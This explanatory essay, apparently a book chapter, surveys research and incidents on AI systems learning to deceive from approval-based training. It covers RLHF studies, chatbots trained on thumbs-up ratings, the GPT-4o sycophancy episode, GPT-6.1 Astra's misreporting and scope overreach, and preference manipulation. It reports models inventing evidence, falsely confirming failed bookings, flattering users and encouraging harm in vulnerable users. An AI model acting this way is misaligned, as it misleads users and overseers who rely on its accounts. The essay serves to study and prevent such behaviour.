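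Now suppose he also sees a fifth piece, which is valid but has a flaw he notices. Suppose he rates it −7, and that he rated the piece with the missed flaw 2 because he believed it was simply valid. The difference shows that he values a flaw at −9. Developers who know about the missed flaw can then lower that piece's score from 2 to −7, although he still thinks there is nothing wrong with it.

This result is encouraging because the judge doesn't have to catch every fake. He only needs to have recognised one flaw, provided that someone else knows which flaws he missed. But the theory assumes that developers know both the actual features of every outcome and what the judge believes about them, and perhaps nobody knows this for the most worrying fakes.

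Lang and Forré relax the requirement by allowing developers to use a broader model that "covers" the judge's true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. If no ambiguity remains in the broader model, developers can use it to infer the judge's values correctly without knowing exactly how he thinks. But a broader model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and may have more.

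In one example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button. The judge watches from below, so he can't tell certain mirror-image positions apart. A model that allows any reward function also allows one that rewards pressing in one position and punishes pressing in its mirror image. The reward and punishment cancel out in everything the judge sees. The ambiguity disappears if developers assume that he doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored, which seems reasonable.

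For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. They hope a simple linear formula can translate the model's internal features into a person's concepts and beliefs. They present this as a preliminary proposal to motivate experiments.

### When the judge responds to the system

The theorem treats the judge's beliefs as a fixed rule for interpreting what he sees. In practice, he might learn that assistants hide errors and become more suspicious, which would change what training rewards. Filan told Emmons that the judge's belief turns out to be wrong whether he is suspicious or trusting. If the judge believes that a robot is 80% likely to be deceptive, it will overjustify, and if he believes the chance is only 1%, it will deceive him.

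The CUDA example shows that this can end well. Suppose again that the installation succeeds half the time. If the assistant is hiding errors, a log that mentions only the drivers always means a hidden failure, so an observant judge who sees one becomes certain of it. His suspicion is now above the 83% threshold, and further training moves the assistant to normal logging. That log then stops appearing, so nothing lowers his suspicion. The result is stable and is the truly optimal policy.

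With a 10% chance of success, the outcome is worse. If the assistant always stopped after the drivers, the judge would learn that a short log means no errors were hidden, and training would then reward hiding them. Once he realized this, training would move the assistant to attempts that leave errors visible, and it would stay there. The judge would no longer be deceived, but the assistant's policy would be worth −2.5, while stopping is worth 1.

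Emmons said the team had thought about a judge who tries to get a better-trained system by strategically choosing how he forms beliefs. The 2024 paper includes an example in which being free to prefer any observations would not help him. In a version with the insulated wall, filling the cavity is the best action but occasionally cracks the plaster, while leaving it empty never does. If the judge prefers smooth walls, the robot leaves the cavity empty because that guarantees a smooth wall. If he prefers cracked walls, the robot simply cracks the plaster. No preference between smooth and cracked walls leads the robot to fill the cavity.

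The judge could avoid this problem if he knew exactly which policy had produced each result. Lang and colleagues prove that a perfect reasoner who knew this and understood how the environment works would value every policy correctly on average, so J_obs would equal J. He wouldn't need to look at the results, because he could calculate each policy's average return in advance, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

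The theorem also assumes that the judge's observations depend only on the state of the world, so it doesn't cover systems that report on their own work, such as an AI that manages someone's savings and tells him they are growing when they are not. It concerns the policy that training would ideally reach, so it doesn't establish whether real training reaches that policy.

Emmons also had in mind judges who can see everything but cannot work out what it means, like a chess player facing a computer that examines ten times as many positions. The paper proves nothing specific about such judges, though other researchers have measured how training on human ratings affects the mistakes people make when they are short of time.

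## Language models trained on the verdicts of hurried raters

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a short public account of the method that Christiano and colleagues had developed, describes the simulated claw that hovered between the camera and the ball. The system began with random movements. Some of these presumably happened to put the claw in front of the ball, and training strengthened them because the judges approved, which didn't require the system to have any concept of a camera or a judge.

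The claw therefore substituted something else for grasping without intending to deceive. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, defines deception by its effect, so a system deceives if its signals give someone a false belief and it benefits from what that person then does. The claw seems to qualify, since it gained approval. But the survey's formal definition also compares the person's belief with the system's own, and the claw probably had no belief about the ball.

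OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. The training method stayed the same. This worked because someone had noticed the trick and a simple visual cue was enough to expose it. Checking a language model's answer about a long text is harder, because the judge may have all the evidence but not enough time to read it.

### Testing hurried judges

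*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people under time pressure could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by telling them to deceive people. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training would produce them without anyone intending it.

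One task was reading comprehension. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words) and two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. Three to five people without a time limit had already established the correct answer. The other task was writing Python programs to solve difficult problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

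The researchers used two small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. Each first learned to imitate examples and then went through reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies and pick the better one.
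- For programming, where there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests.

The programming rule imitated the judges in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, close to the judges' correlation with one another (0.63) and higher than their correlation with true correctness (0.49).

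For the main study, the researchers screened out applicants who were careless or who blindly agreed with the model. They hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them. At 250 words a minute, they could read about a fifth of the passage in that time. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were evaluating.

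| Before → after RLHF | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted as right | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) re-examined the experiment and reported that accuracy with the general reward went from about 52% to about 50%, the same as guessing. They put the programming model's starting accuracy at roughly 35%.

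The bottom row of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise means that its wrong answers to the same questions became more convincing. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

The judges worked at least as hard on the trained model's output. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the reward, so a few gullible people did not account for the result.

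When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on true correctness, accuracy improved, and the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

None of these judges had taken part in the training. The models learned to satisfy a reward model or a pair of easy tests, and what they learned also fooled people. This is more serious than fooling a reward model alone, because a developer can catch that by reading a few samples but may be fooled by outputs that also fool people.

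### What the misleading answers looked like

On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version was better at it. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals. The starting model argued vaguely for the wrong answer. The trained model supported the same answer with made-up quotations about economic studies, including dollar figures for the British and American economies. A judge agreed, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

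The trained model was also more consistent. In one case the starting model's argument shifted from supporting answer A to supporting B, which made the judge suspicious, while the trained model's argument supported the same wrong answer throughout. The trained model also used real sentences from the passage that seemed to support its choice, so a judge who looked them up would find them.

The starting model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five tests the judge wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program.

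The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so judges gave up following the logic and relied on tests, and the model had learned to pass simple ones. The model made fewer of the mistakes that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Training had thus removed many of the errors that hurried judges catch and left the ones they miss, as the same-evidence argument predicts. This doesn't show that the models represented their wrong answers internally as wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity, and on their own RLHF model it did little better than guessing. This kind of detector scored 99.3%, where 50% is guessing, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. One possible explanation is that the sabotaged model has an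 internal switch for bad behaviour and the RLHF model has none, because it just makes mistakes that happen to look good.

### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna and colleagues planned to build on the work, but when they reran the code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The starting model that came with the code already answered B 88.5% of the time.

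They traced this to missing text. During reinforcement learning, the program cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the shortened stories contained enough information to settle the questions, and it answered no for 86% to 88% of them. The reward models didn't receive the story at all, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded.

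A model in this position usually cannot work out the right answer, so it can only produce a convincing fake. The experiment therefore illustrates the same-evidence argument clearly, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a model could earn its reward by being right.

Chandna and colleagues then tested that case for the general reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process far more text, and had the model reason before it answered. As the reward rose during training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

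They also ran a version that kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories short again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model had learned so little about the task, but it does not fully explain the original fall in accuracy, because changing the model or the prompts was enough to prevent that. Chandna and colleagues conclude that the original result is fragile.

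They did not repeat the study with human judges, so nobody knows how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. A rough calculation shows what depends on this. Suppose that judges accept 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original experiment. If accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, then

- before training, 51% × 46.7% ≈ 24% of all answers are wrong and accepted;
- after training, 28% × 70.2% ≈ 20% are.

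The judges would be fooled less often overall, even though each wrong answer was much harder to catch. They would be fooled more often only if they accepted more than 85% of the wrong answers. A user who asks many routine questions may be happy with this tradeoff, but someone who relies on human checking to catch rare and serious errors may not be.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design. A person with a few minutes cannot check a long article either, and the people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had not seen the full text. They added that popular training software often truncates text, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same problem. They stand by the word "unintended" because they neither instructed the models to deceive people nor rewarded them for it.

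Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper never mentions these limits, and that judges in the earlier work had other help, including a tool that checked quotations. This is a reasonable defence of the weak reward model, since hurried judges are a normal part of RLHF and real judges do approve things they haven't checked. It is less convincing as a defence of hiding the story from the model under training, which a developer who wanted correct answers would try hard to avoid.

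The programming result holds up better under criticism. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The reward also resembled how people check code. The main weakness is the small number of judges. With only ten, the rise in their error rate just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

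### Later results

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in the language that models use. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a benchmark about selling products, all four kinds of misleading language measured became more common. On political questions, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unsupported claims by 4.2%, and paltering, which means misleading people with selected truths, by 4.1%. These figures support the idea that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls, but they measure what models wrote and don't show how often readers were misled.

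*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports a contrary result on models that respond to dangerous requests with answers that look harmful but don't work. It compared publicly available models trained only to imitate examples with versions also trained on preference comparisons. The versions trained on preferences faked dangerous answers slightly less often, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). The comparison covered only six models, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Faking a dangerous answer is also different from persuading a judge that a wrong answer is right, and a model could become better at one without changing at the other.

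Both the original reading experiment and its corrected version used small models that are now two or three years old. A more capable model can answer more questions correctly, which leaves fewer occasions for faking, but it can also write a better argument for a wrong answer. The experiments don't show which effect is larger in current models.

Judges should catch more errors when they have more reference material, and *ContextRL* (2026) offers some evidence that they do. It had several models re-judge 30,000 wrong responses that an automated judge had confidently accepted as correct, and the models caught more of the errors when given more material. *ContextRL* also tested the effect of adding wrongly accepted responses to a model's training examples, up to 30% of the total. Performance fell on most benchmarks, most sharply on those that test reasoning, so a judge's mistakes can also make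 the next model perform worse.

The judges in that study were models, which can read a reference solution in seconds. A person with three minutes might gain much less from ten more pages. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or their judges' skill, and they suggest that later work study the latter.

The programming experiment gives the most direct evidence here that approval training can make human judges err more often. The reading experiment shows this effect only for a model that couldn't see most of the text. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the underlying incentive, and they say it has already led commercial systems trained on users' ratings to mislead people.

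### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on "how it communicates back to the user" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

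Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did worse on two safety evaluations that the newspaper does not name. It had also become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping halfway, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes, but it sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

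These reports do not trace the deception to approval training, and OpenAI had yet to investigate the cause. An agent that describes its own work to a judge who cannot watch it could learn to give a flattering account, but rewards for completing tasks might produce similar behaviour without a human judge. This is a serious alternative explanation because, in the experiments on OpenAI's o3, the model broke its promises more often when it believed that an automated grader rewarded completion.

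OpenAI's testers caught the false accounts, so they must have had some way of learning what the model had done. A user who receives only the model's summary may have no way to tell. The company intends to keep the same base model for later versions and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Rewarding honest reporting requires a judge who can compare the model's account with a record of its actions.

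## Chatbots trained on their users' thumbs-up

Many chatbots let users rate the replies they receive with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are free, and training on them should give customers more of what they like. But a user's rating depends on their mood, hopes and opinions, and the chatbot can affect all of these during the conversation. The conversation also gives the chatbot information about the user, while it usually has none about a paid rater.

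Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what this kind of training can produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training. Language models played the users, because repeatedly releasing a manipulative chatbot to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

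In each round, the chatbot talked to many simulated users. The researchers treated the best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an algorithm that can learn from single ratings instead of comparisons, to make replies like those in the best-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst-rated ones less likely. The next round used the updated model.

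The conversations lasted one or two exchanges and were of four kinds:

- In therapy conversations, a user describes a temptation such as drug use or violence and approves if the chatbot encourages him.
- In booking conversations, a user asks for something like a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that he cannot see.
- In advice conversations, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If he tries it, he enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation more highly.
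- In political conversations, a user's question reveals his opinion, and he likes agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. This surprised the researchers, because the original model had behaved almost entirely well, and the algorithm could find new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies. Small differences between acceptable replies were apparently enough to start the shift towards harmful ones.

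The booking chatbot learned that users gave bad ratings when it mentioned the error. It often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether he really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It also sometimes asked for more details, as if it had not yet tried to book.

### Singling out vulnerable users

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is reasonable for bookings, since no user can see the tool's error, but many people who confide in a chatbot would prefer sound advice to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups, with short background descriptions suggesting that some were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement.

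Even when the vulnerable group was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and give everyone else appropriate advice. The model did not need a label saying who was gullible, because it could use other differences in the descriptions.

To see why training favours this, suppose that a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, that the vulnerable 2% approve only of encouragement, and that everyone else approves only of sound advice.

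| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 1.00 |

Targeting gains only 0.04, but the gain is always positive if the model can distinguish the groups. Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to find. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users, and a standard test that includes no such users would miss the problem.

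Williams and colleagues tested their models on two public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one for toxic language. Even the models trained on users who all rewarded bad behaviour often scored about the same as the original model. The therapy model trained on users of whom 2% were vulnerable showed no difference from the original.

Having the model write out its reasoning before replying did not solve the problem either. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, even when this meant misreading his description. Williams and colleagues compare this to motivated reasoning in people, but they caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

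### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The examples did improve the model's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model was safer than it was.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction or a list of principles, having it grade harm on a five-point scale, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

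In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the openly harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce such replies from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. This is harder for users to detect than a false confirmation, because a traveller who has lost interest in the trip may never find out that the booking failed.

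The main weakness of the study is that language models simulated the users. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice conversations were unrealistic, but they argue that only a small minority of real users would need to respond like the simulated ones for the problem to arise. Problematic behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, though all the models were small by current standards. When the team trained on conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly.

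### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI soon had a similar problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

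OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

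A moderate change in the weighting of reward signals can reverse what the model learns. Suppose a candid reply gets 8 points from the primary signal and 5 from users, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the candid reply scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. The two are equal when user ratings make up a third of the total. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own.

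Its account also explains why testing missed the problem:

- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy.
- Small trials with real users looked good because the users liked the model.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the experts' doubts and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. The trials measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and usage, so they relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. If users like flattery, it will appear as an improvement in such a trial.

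OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, train the model explicitly against sycophancy and let users choose between default personalities. The later account said OpenAI was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good.

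OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop training on users' ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI considered the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The episode supports Williams and colleagues' general concern, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account describes an otherwise identical model trained without the new signal. It is also unclear from either account whether the model behaved worse with vulnerable users than with others.

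### Measuring sycophancy

Researchers have since measured several kinds of sycophancy. The simplest kind to test is giving up a correct answer under pressure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the SycEval benchmark, which measures how often a model changes a correct answer to an incorrect one after being challenged. Another benchmark, SYCON Bench, applies pressure over several turns and measures how soon and how often the model changes its position.

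A model that changes its answers erratically can look sycophantic on such a test. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) corrects for this in a study of how models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, answer medical questions. The corrected sycophancy scores were consistently lower than the raw ones, especially for models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models were less sycophantic.

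Perez and colleagues had earlier found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. The two results may be compatible, since a larger model is probably more accurate on medical questions and can keep to the correct answer, while many questions of opinion have no correct answer.

Excessive validation is harder to measure because there is often no agreed right answer. The ELEPHANT benchmark gets around this by using other people's judgments. As *SyPS* (2026) describes, one part consists of posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, and a model counts as sycophantic if it says they were not. Other parts contain 3,027 requests for personal advice and 3,777 statements that rest on unsupported assumptions.

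*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems giving advice about personal relationships approved of users' actions more often than humans did, even when the behaviour was unsafe or unethical. This suggests that chatbots flatter users more than other people do.

Most of these benchmarks rely on researchers' definitions of sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that the field has not studied whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) helps fill this gap by validating an eight-item questionnaire for rating a chatbot's behaviour and then applying it to 838 conversations between people and chatbots. But relying on people's perceptions also has a limit, because they may mistake successful flattery for good advice.

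A high score on any of these tests does not show that user ratings caused the sycophancy, because other kinds of training can also increase sycophancy. For example, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in April 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic (cited in *Pander Score*, 2026).

### Changing what people approve of

A sycophantic chatbot gives a user what he already likes. A chatbot could also change what he likes, so that he sincerely approves of something he would once have rejected. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically.

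In their model, a person's evaluation of an action depends on his cognitive state, θ, which can include his preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the system takes action a in situation s and this leads to situation s′, the person's reward is R_θ(s, a, s′). The action can change θ as well as the situation, so the same action may be worth −100 to him today and 100 tomorrow.

One of their examples involves a man called Bob, who starts with ordinary views. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him with his natural views or returns him to them. Bob's evaluations are:

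| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system acts three times. If it does nothing, Bob keeps his natural views and gives each step 10 points, for a total of 30. If it shows him conspiracy theories every time, he dislikes the first step (−100) but likes the next two (100 each), for a total of 100. A system that maximises the total of his satisfaction at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. With only two steps, it would do nothing, because influencing him would total 0 and doing nothing would total 20.

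The result changes if a different version of Bob evaluates all three steps:

| Whose evaluation counts | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | 30 | 100 | Influence him |
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 | Influence him |

All three rows are ways to "satisfy Bob's preferences", so that instruction does not determine what the system should do. Carroll and colleagues compare the first row to recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time, and the last to standard RLHF, in which people judge a response after it has had a chance to influence them. Under that last objective, influencing Bob scores higher than not influencing him even in a single step, 100 to 10.

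The problem with the first row would remain even if Bob had given a larger negative number to show how much he hated becoming a conspiracy theorist. If he had said −1,000, influencing him would still give a higher total once the system had at least 13 steps, because 12 later steps at 100 each would outweigh the initial loss. Bob could choose a still larger negative number, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his number too. The two versions of Bob would keep raising their numbers without settling whose evaluation should count.

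The mathematics doesn't establish that only the natural Bob should count. Carroll and colleagues show this with another example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI fitness trainer can encourage her to exercise. She doesn't want encouragement while she is tired, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants more. The numbers are exactly the same as Bob's. Someone who thinks the trainer should encourage Diana and the other system should leave Bob alone needs a reason beyond the numbers, such as a view about which influences are legitimate.

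Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. An objective based only on a person's initial preferences, for instance, can preserve his mistakes, as Hibbard's later design can. The most cautious objective allows a system to act only if every version of the person would find the outcome at least as good as having no system. This protects Bob, but it also prevents the trainer from encouraging Diana.

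Training on shorter interactions only partly solves the problem. It would remove the incentive to influence Bob moment by moment, since that influence is rewarded only after three steps, but it can also hide the harm that influence does. A misleading headline, for example, gets a click immediately and loses the reader's trust later.

Bob's case differs from the failed booking because he has no false belief about what the system did. He can see every conspiracy theory it showed him, and his approval is sincere. Better evidence would expose the missing booking but would not change Bob's rating. The examples are deliberately simple and do not show how strongly current chatbots affect people's preferences. OpenAI described an update that fuelled anger, which suggests that a chatbot can affect a user's emotions, but the company did not report whether the effects lasted.

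### Asking again once the consequences are known

One remedy for cases like the failed booking is the hindsight method of *RLHS*, in which the judge sees simulated consequences before giving a rating. In the paper's main experiments, a shopping chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution when none of the three had it.

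The chatbot's usefulness score depended on what the customer bought. A purchase that didn't meet his requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. If he bought a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by what he paid, so the best possible score was 1.

One chatbot trained on immediate ratings achieved an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its usefulness was −0.71. It had learned to claim falsely that products met customers' requirements. When simulated customers rated it after learning whether their purchase was suitable, satisfaction fell to 0.41, but usefulness rose to 0.18.

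The developers then tested two trained models with 200 real people. Participants talked to a chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave another rating.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
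| Usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

The simulator predicts consequences from the product's actual features and ignores the chatbot's claims. If the chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the television in the simulated living room still lacks it. Even a simulator built from the small chatbot's own model raised usefulness to 0.12. Its predictions were less accurate, but the chatbot could not make the predicted outcomes look better by lying.

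The theory behind the method also shows how much hindsight is needed. If the judge sees N steps of consequences, the part he hasn't seen can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step, and γ, a number below 1, determines how quickly later rewards lose importance. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. So with enough hindsight, the judge's choices come very close to those he would make after seeing everything he will ever see.

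But some consequences may never reach him. Suppose a customer asks for free-range eggs and the chatbot recommends eggs from caged hens. If the two kinds of egg look and taste the same, the same-evidence argument applies however long he waits, and he may be just as satisfied a year later.

A simulation could reveal the truth if its designers gave it accurate information about the hens and showed that information to the judge. The shopping experiments could do the same for products because the researchers had a complete table of their features. This approach would correct a deception that the customer would never discover himself, but only if someone else already knew the relevant fact. A simulator that had learned from the same false labels would repeat the mistake.

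People may also miss harm in hindsight when they have decided not to act. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information before their later rating. Similarly, a traveller whom a chatbot had talked out of a trip would not learn by staying at home that the booking had failed.

If the system has changed the judge's preferences, waiting to ask for feedback can make the problem worse. The theory in *RLHS* treats the user's preferences as fixed, so it does not cover someone like Bob, who would give the first conspiracy theory −100 if asked before it affected him, but 100 if asked afterwards. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has the same weakness. It could help with users who come to regret following flattering advice, but users whose views the flattery has changed may still be satisfied years later.

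## Christiano's approval-directed agent

Since Bob would reject the first conspiracy theory beforehand and praise it afterwards, a designer could ask him beforehand. In 2014 Paul Christiano, later lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, proposed a design based on this kind of question. His essay, available online as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, describes a machine that chooses each action by predicting what a particular person would think of it. Most AI safety work at the time instead assumed that advanced machines would pursue goals, and looked for goals that people could accept.

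Christiano calls the person Hugh and the machine Arthur. Arthur chooses in two steps:

1. It estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length.
2. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Hugh doesn't normally rate anything himself, so he can relax while overseeing many such machines. If Arthur could answer questions in ordinary language, it could ask itself what score from 0 to 1 Hugh would give an action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

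This is mostly advance approval, with a small element of idealised approval because Hugh gets time to think. Christiano deliberately kept that time short, because someone who thought for a very long time, or found himself inside a thought experiment, might come to care about different things. A few hours at a desk should not change Hugh much.

### One decision scored in two ways

Suppose Arthur manages Hugh's savings and has lost some of them. Tomorrow it can either report the loss or mislead Hugh about it. The scores below are invented and range from 0 to 10.

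| Action | Hugh's approval tomorrow | Present Hugh's rating of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Report the loss | 4 | 8 |
| Mislead Hugh | 9 | 1 |

If Arthur wants Hugh's approval tomorrow, misleading him scores 9 and reporting the loss scores 4. By then Hugh will have read the false report, and he will rate the results he thinks he got. If Arthur instead goes by how Hugh sees each action now, reporting the loss scores 8 and misleading him scores 1. Hugh hasn't read the false report yet, so he understands that the action would mislead him, and he doesn't want that.

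The chance of being caught also stops mattering. Suppose Hugh catches the lie with probability p and then gives −10. Misleading him is worth 9 − 19p on average in tomorrow's approval, which beats 4 whenever p is below about 0.26. But present Hugh rates misleading him at 1, even if the lie is certain to succeed. The agent therefore gains nothing from even a perfect deception, provided that present Hugh knows what he is rating.

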